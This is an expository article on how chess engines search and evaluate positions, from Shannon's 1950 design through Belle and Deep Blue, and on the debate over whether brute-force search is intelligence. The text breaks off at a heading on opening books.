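# Chess engines and the debate over whether brute-force success is intelligence

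## How a chess program chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. The strongest engines play far better than any person, and most of them do it by repeating a few simple operations an enormous number of times. They list the legal moves, make one on an internal board, give the resulting position a number, and compare the numbers. None of these steps takes skill at chess. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for more than seventy years over whether the whole process counts as intelligent. Some hold that such a program does not think, however well it plays, because it understands nothing. Others conclude that chess, to most people's surprise, never needed intelligence. Still others reply that all thinking, including human thinking, consists of small steps that are not themselves thinking.

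The debate matters because a long tradition, described in the historian Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), treated chess as the summit of human intellect and skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum traces the same attitude among the founders of artificial intelligence to a strand of Western philosophy that ranked logic above bodily, emotional and social abilities. One of those founders, Herbert Simon, wrote with William Chase in 1973 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

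The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the basic design of a chess program at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that skilful chess is generally thought to require thinking, so a machine that played it well would force people either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking", and people have since done both.

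That engines outplay people is a matter of measurement. Chess players carry Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, who designed the system. The zero of the scale means nothing (the regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, call the scale arbitrary), and only the difference between two ratings carries information. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, comes very close to a formula in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*:

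E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) gives an estimated rating of 3200 for the best engine of 2011 and 2851 for the highest-rated human to that point, the former world champion Garry Kasparov. By the formula, the engine should take 88 points from 100 games against a player with Kasparov's rating. Engines have improved a great deal since. In February 2026 CCRL (2026), which tests engines, rated Stockfish 18, a leading engine, at 4103 on its list for a chess variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. The formula can't be used to compare that rating with a human's, because it holds only among players who meet one another, and the list contains only programs.

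### Listing moves and building a tree

Shannon began by assigning a number to each of the 64 squares: 0 if it is empty, 1 to 6 for a White pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen or king, and the same numbers with a minus sign for Black. To generate a bishop's moves, the program reads the squares outward along each of the four diagonals and lists each empty square as a possible move. If it reaches an enemy piece, it lists the capture and stops searching that diagonal. It also stops at a friendly piece or the edge of the board. After running the matching routine for every piece, the program makes each listed move on the internal board and discards any that leaves its own king in check.

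A program with this much can already play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played against that strategy and usually checkmated it in four or five moves.

To play better, the program has to look ahead. It tries every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on. The resulting positions form the game tree, with the current position at the root. Each layer of the tree is one ply, a move by one side, so a search eight ply deep looks four moves ahead for each player. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives 35 as the average number of legal moves in a position. One ply therefore yields about 35 positions, two ply about 1,200, and four ply about 1.5 million.

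In principle, a program could follow every branch to the end of the game and work backward. Chess has no chance or hidden information, and its rules bring every game to an end, so each position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Shannon estimated how long it would take to find out which. With about 30 legal moves for each side, a move and its reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10^90 years. At that rate, 10^120 lines would actually take about 10^106 years.

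Shannon's other route to perfect play was a dictionary listing the right move for every possible position, which would need about 10^43 entries. Programmers have since built such dictionaries, called endgame tablebases, for positions with only a few pieces left. An engine that reaches one of these positions looks up the result.

### Scoring positions

Since the program cannot search to the end of the game, it needs a way to judge unfinished positions. It uses an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number without looking further ahead. Some games have a perfect evaluation function. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary shows who is winning, and a machine that applies it plays perfectly with almost no search. Nobody has found such a rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anybody would.

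Shannon turned some of the rules of thumb that chess players had developed over several centuries into a formula. It counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and subtracts Black's total from White's. It also subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (pawns that others cannot easily defend) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, again as differences between the sides. The king counts as 200, more than all the other pieces together, so losing it outweighs any other gain. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, which gives a score of 5 − 3 = 2. If White also has one more doubled pawn and one more isolated pawn than Black, and six fewer legal moves, the score drops by 1 for the pawns and 0.6 for the moves, to 0.4. White is slightly better, by about half a pawn.

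Shannon gave the formula only as an illustration. He called its weights rough estimates, and every principle in it has exceptions. Later programs, including IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used longer formulas of the same general sort. Stockfish now uses a small neural network, NNUE, instead of a hand-written formula, but the network also takes a position and returns a number.

### Minimax, and the lines a program can skip

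The program scores the positions at the end of its search tree, but it has to choose a move at the root. It does this with minimax, a rule that picks the move leading to the best score if the opponent always makes the best reply.

If White can make a knight move, a bishop move or a pawn move, and Black has three replies to each, there are nine possible positions after two ply. The evaluation function scores them from White's side, so White wants a high number and Black a low one. If Black's replies to the knight move lead to scores of 3, 5 and 4, Black will choose the reply that scores 3, so the knight move is worth 3 to White. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this layer by layer back to the current position, taking the minimum score where Black chooses and the maximum where White does.

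Plain minimax scores all nine positions, but the program can skip some of them and still choose the same move. Black's first reply to the bishop move leads to a score of 2, so the bishop move can be worth no more than 2 to White. White already has a move worth 3, so the program drops the bishop move without scoring Black's other two replies. It drops the pawn move too, because Black's first reply there leads to a score of 1.

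| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| Bishop | 2, not examined, not examined | at most 2 |
| Pawn | 1, not examined, not examined | at most 1 |

White plays the knight move, and the program has examined five end positions instead of nine. Skipping the other four is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White can already count on, which is 3 in the example once the program has scored the knight move. Beta is the score Black can already hold White to, and it comes into play in deeper trees. The search leaves a position as soon as it proves so good for one side that the other side would not allow it. Alpha-beta pruning gives exactly the same score as full minimax.

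The saving depends on the order of the moves. Had the program started with the pawn move, it would have had a bar of 1 or lower to compare against, and it might have had to score all nine positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 how few end positions are enough when the program always tries the best move first. With b moves in every position and a depth of d ply, the count is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

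where the brackets round d/2 up and down to a whole number. For the small tree that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The formula has a simple reading. To show that White can get at least 3, the program has to check every Black reply to the knight move, which takes three positions. To show that White can get no more than 3, it needs one good Black reply to each of White's moves, which again takes three. The position that scores 3 does both jobs, hence the minus one.

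With 35 legal moves in each position and a search 8 plies deep (four moves by each side), full minimax scores 35^8 positions, about 2.25 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning scores only 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, about 3 million, which lets a program search roughly twice as deep for the same work.

Chess programs come close to the best case, in which the best move is always tried first. They try captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move, along with moves that caused a cutoff elsewhere in the tree. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues collected published figures for four chess programs, whose searches were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size. They also tested a chess, a checkers and an Othello program. When a cutoff occurred well above the bottom of the tree, the first move tried had produced it more than 90 percent of the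 time. They cautioned that searches to an odd number of ply make a program look more efficient, because move order matters less in the last layer, and that the usual minimum is not the smallest possible, because a different refutation may have a smaller tree under it.

### Searching in rounds

No one can tell in advance how deep a program playing against the clock will have time to search, so the standard method is iterative deepening. The program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two, then three, and when time runs out it plays the best move from the last search it completed.

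Programmers who tried searching in rounds around 1970, each round one ply deeper than the last, were surprised to find that it often took less time than going straight to the final depth. The earlier rounds do add positions to score. On the best-case formula with 35 moves, the program scores about 1.7 million positions in the rounds from one to seven ply, on top of the 3 million in the eighth. According to Marsland, the program uses each round to decide which moves to try first in the next, and better ordering means more cutoffs. To do this, it has to store its results.

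A chess program stores each position it has searched in a transposition table, along with the position's score, the depth of the search behind that score and the best move it found. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position (a player can bring out the knight and then the bishop, or the bishop and then the knight), and without the table the program would repeat the same work. When a position turns up again, the program can reuse the score if the earlier search went deep enough. Otherwise, it still has a good move to try first.

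Looking up a position must take almost no time, and Albert Zobrist found a way to do this in 1970. The program assigns a random number to each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. It combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a single key using exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that undoes itself when applied twice. To update the key after an ordinary move, the program takes out the number for the piece on its old square and puts in the number for the piece on its new one. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising repeated positions cut the smallest possible chess tree at nine ply by a factor of about four.

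### Where the search stops

The position at the last ply of a search may be in the middle of an exchange. In Shannon's example, White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's queen in return. If the search stops between the two captures, the evaluation function wrongly scores White as nine pawns ahead.

The remedy is to score only quiet positions. When the program reaches its set depth, it runs a quiescence search, a narrow extra search that follows captures, and in some programs checks or pawn promotions, until none are left. Either side may also decline to capture and accept the current score, because players don't have to make bad captures. Shannon had already proposed a test that treats a position as unstable if, for example, a piece of lower value attacks one of higher value.

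Even with quiescence search, a program that can't avoid a loss may choose moves that delay it past the last ply searched, where the score no longer includes it. This is called the horizon effect. Marsland illustrates it with a position in which Black's queen cannot escape a White bishop. Black can move four pawns into the bishop's path, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them, which uses up eight ply. An eight-ply search ends with the queen still on the board, so the program scores the line as a queen saved for four pawns. In fact Black loses the four pawns and then the queen. A deeper search has the same problem at a later ply, and Marsland wrote in 1991 that all programs showed the effect.

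### Shannon's two types of program

Everything described so far follows what Shannon called a type A strategy, which examines every legal move to a set depth and then applies minimax. Programmers also call it full-width search. Shannon expected it to play badly. Searching three moves ahead for each side required about a billion evaluations, which would take over sixteen minutes per move even at one microsecond each, a very optimistic speed for 1950. The search would still be shallow, and it would stop at a fixed depth even if a king was in check.

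Strong players consider far fewer positions. Shannon cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked masters to think aloud over a position. In one typical case, the master considered 44 positions. Shannon's type B strategy, or selective search, was meant to give a program some of this selectivity. The program follows forcing lines until they settle down, and it uses a second rule to decide whether a move is worth exploring at all, giving high marks to checks, captures and attacks and low marks to most other moves. The second rule is risky because a move that seems to give away a piece may be the strongest on the board, and a program that screens it out at the start will never find it.

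Even with these improvements, Shannon thought the method relied too much on "brute force", and compared it to a beginner with a few principles, no experience and tremendous energy for calculation. The phrase stuck, and here it means finding good moves mainly by examining very many positions with simple rules. How well it describes any particular program is part of the dispute. Shannon did not regard brute force as a disgrace, and pointed out that a program's designer could in theory work out every move it would make, but would still probably lose to it if both had the same time to think. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950), a popular version of the argument, lists the machine's advantages as speed, accuracy, patience and freedom from nerves, and the human's as flexibility, imagination and the capacity to learn.

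Shannon and the early programmers favoured type B, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* notes that they did so without knowing about alpha-beta pruning. With 30 legal moves in each position, a full-width search of three moves a side has 729 million end positions. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move order reduces that to about 54,000, which would take about a twentieth of a second at Shannon's figure of one microsecond per position.

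## Why programs that searched every move overtook programs that imitated people

Alan Turing wrote a chess program before any computer could run it. He and the economist David Champernowne settled its rules in 1948, and in 1952 Turing played it by hand against Alick Glennie, a colleague at Manchester, taking about half an hour to work out each of the program's moves on paper. The program searched every legal move and every reply, then followed captures until the position was quiet. It scored the end positions mainly by material, with a queen at 10 and a bishop at 3½, and broke ties with a second formula for mobility and king safety. It lost in 29 moves. Turing's 1953 list of questions about machines and chess, which Prost reproduces, starts with whether a machine could obey the rules, then asks whether it could improve with experience, and ends with whether it could have feelings.

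This was a type A program with a quiescence search added. Most of the well-known American programs of the next fifteen years searched only selected moves instead, because computers were slow and the masters de Groot studied seemed to need only a few dozen positions. Alex Bernstein's 1958 program at IBM used a fixed series of questions about each position (is the king in check? can either side win material?) to pick seven moves. Searching four ply this way gives 7^4, or 2,401, end positions, compared with about 1.5 million for a full-width search without pruning.

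### Moves that serve a goal

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted to understand how people cope with problems too large to work through completely. In 1958 they described a chess program that chose moves by their purpose. It worked from a list of goals, such as protecting the king, keeping the material balance, controlling the centre and developing the pieces, and ordered them according to the state of the game.

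Each goal had its own move generator, which proposed only moves that served that goal. In a quiet opening position, the material generator might propose nothing, while the centre generator proposed advancing the king's or queen's pawn two squares. The program then looked ahead from each proposed move, again following only moves relevant to some goal, until it reached positions where no goal required action. It kept a separate value for each goal instead of adding everything into one number, as Shannon's formula does. It compared these values one goal at a time, in order, so a small gain on the first goal outweighed any gain on a later one. It could also stop at the first move that met a preset standard instead of searching for the best one.

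A programmer can easily see why a program like this chose a move, but it played weak chess. The 1958 work contains one of the first appearances of alpha-beta pruning, though Marsland notes that others trace the idea to John McCarthy's group at MIT. Pruning later helped full-width search far more than it helped programs built on goals.

Simon was sure where the work was heading. In a talk in November 1957 he forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules kept it out. When the ten years were up, the leading program was Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and others had written at MIT. It could beat most casual players, and Prost puts an early version at about 1500, the level of an average club player. The world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997, and the winner, Deep Blue, relied mainly on search. (Simon held that Deep Blue was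 thinking all the same.)

A match played by telegraph in 1966 and 1967 was an early sign that imitating people might be the weaker approach. A program from MIT and Stanford, which searched only moves it rated plausible, played four games against a program from a Moscow physics institute, which searched every move to a fixed depth. The Moscow program drew the two games in which it searched three ply and won the two in which it searched five.

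### Two champions try to write down what they know

Poor chess skill among programmers may not fully explain why the early selective programs failed, because a master also had trouble with the approach. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, worked on a program called Pioneer from the 1970s. It chose a target, usually an enemy piece, and found the paths by which a piece could attack it. Then it added the moves other pieces could make to help or obstruct the attack, and ignored the rest of the board. On a few set positions, Botvinnik reported search trees of a couple of hundred positions or fewer, roughly as many as a human master considers. Pioneer never competed in a tournament. Solving a position whose answer the designer already knows is much easier than playing a game, where the program's rules may have to work in forty positions in a row.

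Hans Berliner, a world champion at correspondence chess, worked on chess programs as a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He accepted tree search for checking a move but not for finding one, because finding moves by search makes the tree too wide to search deeply. His 1974 program tried to work out why a line of play had turned out badly. It checked whether the first move of the line was to blame, and if the cause was an existing threat, it looked for moves that met the threat. Berliner had to supply all of this knowledge by hand, and any gap in it could cause a blunder. The program never rivalled the one that a group of students at Northwestern University had begun in their spare time in 1968.

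### Northwestern drops its move chooser

The Northwestern program, called Chess, also began as a selective searcher. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote it, won the first three North American computer championships with it, from 1970 to 1972. In passages reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they describe Chess 3.6 as a low class C player (class C runs from 1400 to 1599 on the American scale) whose luck would soon end in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". The program used one crude evaluation function both to score the positions at the end of the search and to decide, higher in the tree, which few moves to search at all, so the function's errors affected both steps.

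In 1973 they rewrote the program. At the suggestion of Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, they threw out the plausible-move generator and searched every move, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Chess 4.0 won that year's championship within months, with little testing. In January 1974 it entered a tournament with 50 human players and, according to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020), scored 4½ out of 6, a performance rating of 1736. That is some 200 to 300 points above its predecessor's rating, though six games are a small sample. The rewrite also added iterative deepening and a transposition table, so full-width search doesn't explain all of the improvement.

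The next results are better evidence, because this time the program stayed the same while the computer changed. In 1976 Slate and Atkin ran the previous year's version on a more powerful Control Data machine and entered it in the class B section of a California tournament. It won all five games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that this surprised Slate and Atkin as much as anyone, since they had consistently rated it at about class C. In February 1977, on a still faster machine, it won the Minnesota Open against opponents up to expert level (2000 and above). That September, in a game with five minutes a side, it beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, who called it a genius partway through.

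At slow time limits, a strong player could still beat Chess 4.5. David Levy, an International Master, had bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He beat Chess 4.5 in April 1977 with quiet play that, in Frey's view, exploited its inability to make long-range plans, and he won the bet by beating Chess 4.7 in 1978.

### What one discarded move costs

In theory, a program that searches only selected moves has a large advantage over one that searches every move. If it keeps seven moves out of 35 in each position, alpha-beta pruning with perfect move order needs 7^4 + 7^4 − 1 = 4,801 end positions for an eight-ply search. A full-width search to the same depth needs about 3 million, and with that much work the selective program could search nearly twice as deep.

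The calculation assumes that the right move is always among the seven. Minimax takes a position's value from its best move alone, so if the chooser leaves that move out, the score is wrong however carefully the program examines the others. Suppose the chooser keeps the right move 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it does so at every step of an eight-ply line is 0.95^8, or about 66 percent, so about one search in three would miss a move in the line of best play. This estimate is too high, since many positions have more than one good move. But the program has to run a new search for each of its roughly forty moves in a game, and one blunder can lose the game.

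Rules of thumb also rank some strong moves low, such as sacrifices, so a program that uses them to choose which moves to examine makes errors where they do the most harm. Most positions in a search tree arise from bad moves, which the program has to examine in order to reject. These positions look little like the ones that chess principles describe, and the reply that refutes a bad move is often a single capture that breaks those principles.

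Full-width search devotes most of its effort to bad moves, but alpha-beta pruning keeps the work on each one small. The wasted effort reduces the search depth, perhaps by several ply, and a faster computer can make up the difference. More speed can't help a program find a move that its selection rules have already discarded. Cray Blitz, the world computer champion of 1983, originally discarded some moves in every position. According to Marsland, the time this saved was often not worth the risk, and its programmers dropped the practice when they got a faster machine.

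### Belle and the value of one more ply

If search depth mattered most, the obvious step was to build a machine for it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built one with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories. Their machine, Belle, could only play chess. Its move generator had a circuit for each of the 64 squares, and the circuits signalled to one another along ranks, files and diagonals. In one step the hardware found the most valuable enemy piece open to capture, and in another it found the least valuable piece that could take it. A conventional program has to search outward square by square to find these pieces. Belle's hardware produced moves in nearly the order that alpha-beta pruning needs to work well. Other circuits scored the positions.

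In December 1978 Belle beat Chess 4.7, then the reigning computer champion, while searching about 5,000 positions a second to its opponent's 3,600. By 1980 Belle searched 160,000 a second on a machine that cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At that speed it could look eight or nine ply ahead. Belle tied for first at the 1980 world computer championship with Chaos, one of the last strong selective programs, and won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. But this was one play-off between programs on very different hardware, and Chaos had beaten Chess 4.0 at the first world championship in 1974. In 1983 Belle became the first machine to earn the American title of master.

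Thompson also isolated the effect of depth by having Belle play itself. In the first experiment, published in 1982, versions that differed only by one ply of search depth played 20-game matches, at depths from three to eight ply. In the second, he and Condon matched every version from four to nine ply against every other, also over 20 games. Each extra ply was worth 246 rating points on average in the first experiment and 217 in the second. These figures come from applying the formula for expected scores to the match results. For example, the three-ply version took 4 points out of 20 from the four-ply version, so the deeper one scored 0.8, and 400 × log₁₀(0.8/0.2) is 241 points. The gain was surprisingly steady from one ply to the next. *A short history of computer chess* estimates that searching one ply deeper requires about a five-fold increase in speed, so anyone who could keep increasing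 speed could apparently keep increasing strength.

Most people expected each extra ply of search to add less strength as depth increased, but for eighteen years nobody could show it. Heinz (2000) explained in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that the matches were too short to reveal any decline. The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). The five-ply version of Belle scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply version, or 0.725, with a standard error of 0.1. The 95 percent range for its true score therefore runs from about 0.53 to 0.92, an advantage of anywhere from 20 to 425 rating points. Other teams repeated the experiment with their own programs in the 1990s and also found gains of roughly 200 points a ply, but again played too few games.

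Heinz ran the commercial program Fritz 6 against itself for 14,650 games:

| Depths (ply) | Games | Deeper version won | Drawn | Lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
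| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The seven-ply version also scored 0.725, but over 3,000 games, which narrows its advantage to between 155 and 183 points. Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that a ply was worth less at 9 to 12 ply than at 6 to 8, and Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for this. As depth increased, the deeper version still lost about one game in nine, but more of its wins became draws, probably because a shallower opponent that already sees ten ply ahead makes fewer mistakes. Fritz also extended some lines and cut others short, so its depths are nominal and don't match Belle's exactly. A nominal ply is worth even less in current engines, which are far more selective. A reply to jack512 in *Computer Chess Strength*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, estimated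 it at about 50 points.

The decline in rating gain from each extra ply hardly mattered to the argument of the early 1980s. At the depths Belle searched, another ply still added well over 100 rating points, and nobody knew how to reliably gain 100 points by adding chess knowledge to a program.

### An unwelcome result

Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that people first took up computer chess to understand the human mind, but it became a quest to get the most out of hardware and software. Many artificial intelligence researchers disliked this shift away from the mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program played weakly, but it was based on claims about how a person might choose a move, which psychologists could test, and Belle's victories provided no such claims. Those victories also reflected badly on the field's methods. Marsland wrote in 1991 that nearly everything its leading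 figures had proposed for choosing moves had failed, while simple ideas and hard work had succeeded. He found that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept that search depth could substitute for knowledge. He thought they would have to accept search as an essential part of intelligent systems, and that many activities people call intellectual or creative might reduce to basic computations, a notion he called unnatural.

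By the mid-1980s Berliner had changed course and was leading the team behind Hitech, a machine that generated its moves on custom chips and searched as Belle did, but with more chess knowledge in its evaluation. His group also built Lotech, a version with much of that knowledge removed, and repeated Thompson's experiment on both. An extra ply added 195 points to Hitech's rating and 232 to Lotech's. The difference would make sense if knowledge and depth can partly replace each other, but it may be noise, since each match had 16 games.

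In 1984 a panel in San Francisco discussed when a computer would be beyond challenge at chess. Monroe Newborn, who had organised the first computer tournaments, said in five years. Robert Hyatt, of Cray Blitz, said around the end of the century. Thompson said "eventually, it is inevitable", and Marsland said never, or not until somebody knew the limits of human skill.

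## Deep Blue and its matches with Kasparov

In 1985, Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to put a move generator like Belle's on a single chip. Hsu admits in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that the title is close to the truth. Hsu (1999) recalled that one early goal was simply to see what a machine like Belle would do at a thousand times the speed.

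The chip went first into ChipTest, which searched about 500,000 positions a second, and then into Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, and over 25 consecutive games it performed at more than 2650 on the American rating scale. IBM took over the project in 1989 and hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell. Kasparov beat Deep Thought easily in a two-game match that year.

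Hsu concluded that Deep Thought was a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. Each tournament opponent plays the machine once, but a match opponent plays it repeatedly, learns its weaknesses and steers every game toward them. David Levy had done this to Cray Blitz in 1984, winning 4–0 against a program of roughly equal strength.

The first machine named Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer at tournament time limits. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the program's weaknesses, and he won the last two games to take the match 4–2. The machine searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, more than seventy times as many as Deep Thought, and Hsu took its defeat as a sign that computing speed alone was not enough.

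For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. Hsu redesigned the chip to hold as much knowledge as would fit, and made the weight of each item adjustable from software. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on the program's chess from August 1996. Hsu thought more software work could have made the whole system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

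### One move through three layers

The 1997 machine ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for 480 chips in total. One processor acted as the master and the other 29 as workers. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), the master ran the first rounds of each search alone, since it could finish them quickly with its own 16 chips, and spread the work across the machine as the rounds grew deeper.

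In a twelve-ply search, the master processor searches the first four ply. With pruning, four ply multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand (roughly 35², since pruning halves the effective depth). The master distributes these positions among all 30 processors, which search four ply further and pass the resulting million or so positions to the chips. The chips search the last four ply and run the quiescence search, and their results return through the processors to the master. Each chip reports only whether a position is better or worse than a test value, rather than its exact score, which is all that alpha-beta pruning needs for most moves.

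Each of Deep Blue's chess chips was a complete chess machine. It processed a position in about ten clock cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds, or 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position. The software on the processors handled less than one percent of all positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth, so the programmers could make the upper part of the search as elaborate as they liked with almost no loss of speed.

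The logs that IBM later published show how Deep Blue chose its moves. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2015) prints the entry for its eleventh move in the fifth game of the 1997 match, when it was playing Black. After 11 seconds the program had finished its eighth round of search, and castling was its first choice, with a score of exactly zero. Castling was still first after the ninth round. In the tenth, its score dropped to −0.15 of a pawn, and the program found that pushing a pawn on the edge of the board two squares scored −0.05. It ran out of time in the eleventh round, after 178 seconds, and pushed the pawn. John Nunn, an English grandmaster who annotated the match, thought the move was good and surprising for a computer. Kasparov took it as evidence that a person had helped.

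Hsu gives the machine's sustained speed as 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report about 100 million in positions full of forcing moves, close to 200 million in quiet ones, and an average of 126 million across all match searches longer than a minute. At that average, a three-minute search examines about 23 billion positions. Such a search reached a full-width depth of 12.2 ply on average, though in crowded middlegame positions, like the one above, the program often completed only ten or eleven.

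### Credit for forcing moves

Deep Blue's search depth of 12.2 ply was a minimum, and many lines went much further. In 1997 the software followed the most forcing lines to about 40 ply.

Deep Blue used a system of credits to decide which lines to search more deeply. A move earned credit for the side that played it if it was forced or nearly forced. The credit was large if the move was the only legal one, substantial if it was much better than all the others, and smaller if two or three moves were about equally good. Threats, checks, captures and the advance of a dangerous pawn could also earn credit. The program kept a separate total for each side and, when enough credit had built up, used it to search that line deeper. Because small credits had to accumulate first, the search did not extend after every check. Assigning credit took a lot of computation, because the program could only find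 that one move was much better than the rest by searching the rest as well.

Campbell and colleagues reckoned that all this cost them about two ply of full-width search. On the rule of thumb that each extra ply takes about five times the speed, two ply is a factor of 25, so the great bulk of the machine's effort went into the extended lines. They had two reasons for accepting the price. Strong players calculate some lines much further than any uniform search can reach, and Deep Thought had learned this the hard way in a correspondence match with the International Master Mike Valvo, who had plainly looked far deeper than the machine. The team also distrusted the opposite method, cutting weak-looking moves short, because it wanted insurance against simple errors. With a minimum depth for nearly everything, the program would not overlook a plain blunder. (The 1997 chip could discard irrelevant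 moves in the last few ply, so even the minimum was not perfectly full-width.)

It is harder to say whether Deep Blue gained by giving up two ply of depth for its extensions. If it benefited from depth as Fritz did in Heinz's experiment, two more ply would have added fewer than 170 rating points, and the extensions had to add more than the lost ply would have for the trade to be worthwhile. Either way, the design combines Shannon's two types, with a very large type B search extending a type A search, so "brute force" describes only part of it.

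### Eight thousand patterns

Deep Blue's evaluation function was a sum, like Shannon's formula, but with many more terms. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 version, and each had a value. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square.

Campbell and colleagues use rooks on files (the columns of the board) as their example. A rook is worth more on a file without pawns than behind a pawn of its own side. Circuits on the chip detect the pawns on the file and use the result to look up a number in a small table, which the chip adds to the position's score. Suppose the table held these invented values, measured in pawns: 0 for a rook stuck behind its own pawn, 0.10 for a file with only an enemy pawn on it and 0.25 for an empty file. If a series of exchanges cleared the stuck rook's file, the score would go up by a quarter of a pawn. The programmers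 could change every number in such a table before a search, but adding a new kind of pattern was harder because the chip's own circuits recognised a fixed set. Hsu had given the chip a connection for an external circuit that could recognise new patterns, but the team did not use it in the 1997 match.

King safety was more complicated to evaluate because nobody knows where a king will end up before it has castled. Deep Blue's chip therefore computed three values: one for castling on the king's side, one for castling on the queen's side and one for staying in the centre. Each was based on the attacking pieces, the pawns in front of the king and the squares around it. The chip then combined the three, giving more weight to a destination that was safer or easier to reach. It also scaled the result according to the pieces left on the board, since an exposed king matters much less once the queens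 are gone.

Deep Blue's chip took eleven clock cycles to evaluate a position fully, longer than it spent on an average position. It first made a one-cycle estimate that covered large factors such as material. In a twelve-ply search, between 60 and 90 percent of positions are more than a pawn out of balance, because a search that tries every move includes many terrible ones. The quick estimate was enough for most of these, and only about 15 percent of positions needed the full evaluation.

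A bug accidentally let Hsu test how much the chip's knowledge mattered. Early in 1997, the first new chip ran at a tenth to a fifth of its proper efficiency and with its clock turned down, making it about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. It played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all. Because the speeds were similar, the chip's evaluation and search method are the most likely explanations for the wins. Over 40 games, some of them with more chips, the score was 95 percent, but Hsu warned against inferring a rating from that because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same few positional weaknesses.

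### What 480 chips were worth

Deep Blue's 480 chess chips together searched less than 480 times as effectively as one chip. Alpha-beta pruning uses the result of one search to cut the next one short, and chips that search at the same time do not have each other's results.

Any parallel search must either do unnecessary work or leave some chips waiting, as the small tree from the first section illustrates. A single chip that starts with the knight move, White's best, scores only five of the nine positions. If three chips start together on one White move each, none has a score to compare against, so each scores all three of Black's replies. They finish in three steps instead of five, a speed-up of 1.7 from three chips, but score nine positions instead of five. It would be better to put all three chips on the knight move first and then share out the other two moves. That takes two steps and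 scores no unnecessary positions, but one chip has nothing to do in the second step.

Campbell and colleagues measured the speedup from adding chips on a single processor with up to 24 of them. In quiet positions, 24 chips were about 18 times as fast as one, an efficiency of 75 percent. In positions with many deep forcing lines, they were only about 7 times as fast, an efficiency of 30 percent, because the extended lines make some branches of the tree much larger than others, and nobody knows in advance which. For the whole machine, the team could only estimate efficiency indirectly, at about 8 percent in forcing positions and 12 percent in quiet ones. By that estimate, 480 chips did the work of 38 to 58. If each additional ply takes five times the work, 480 chips could search about two and a half ply deeper than one chip.

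### Openings from 700,000 games

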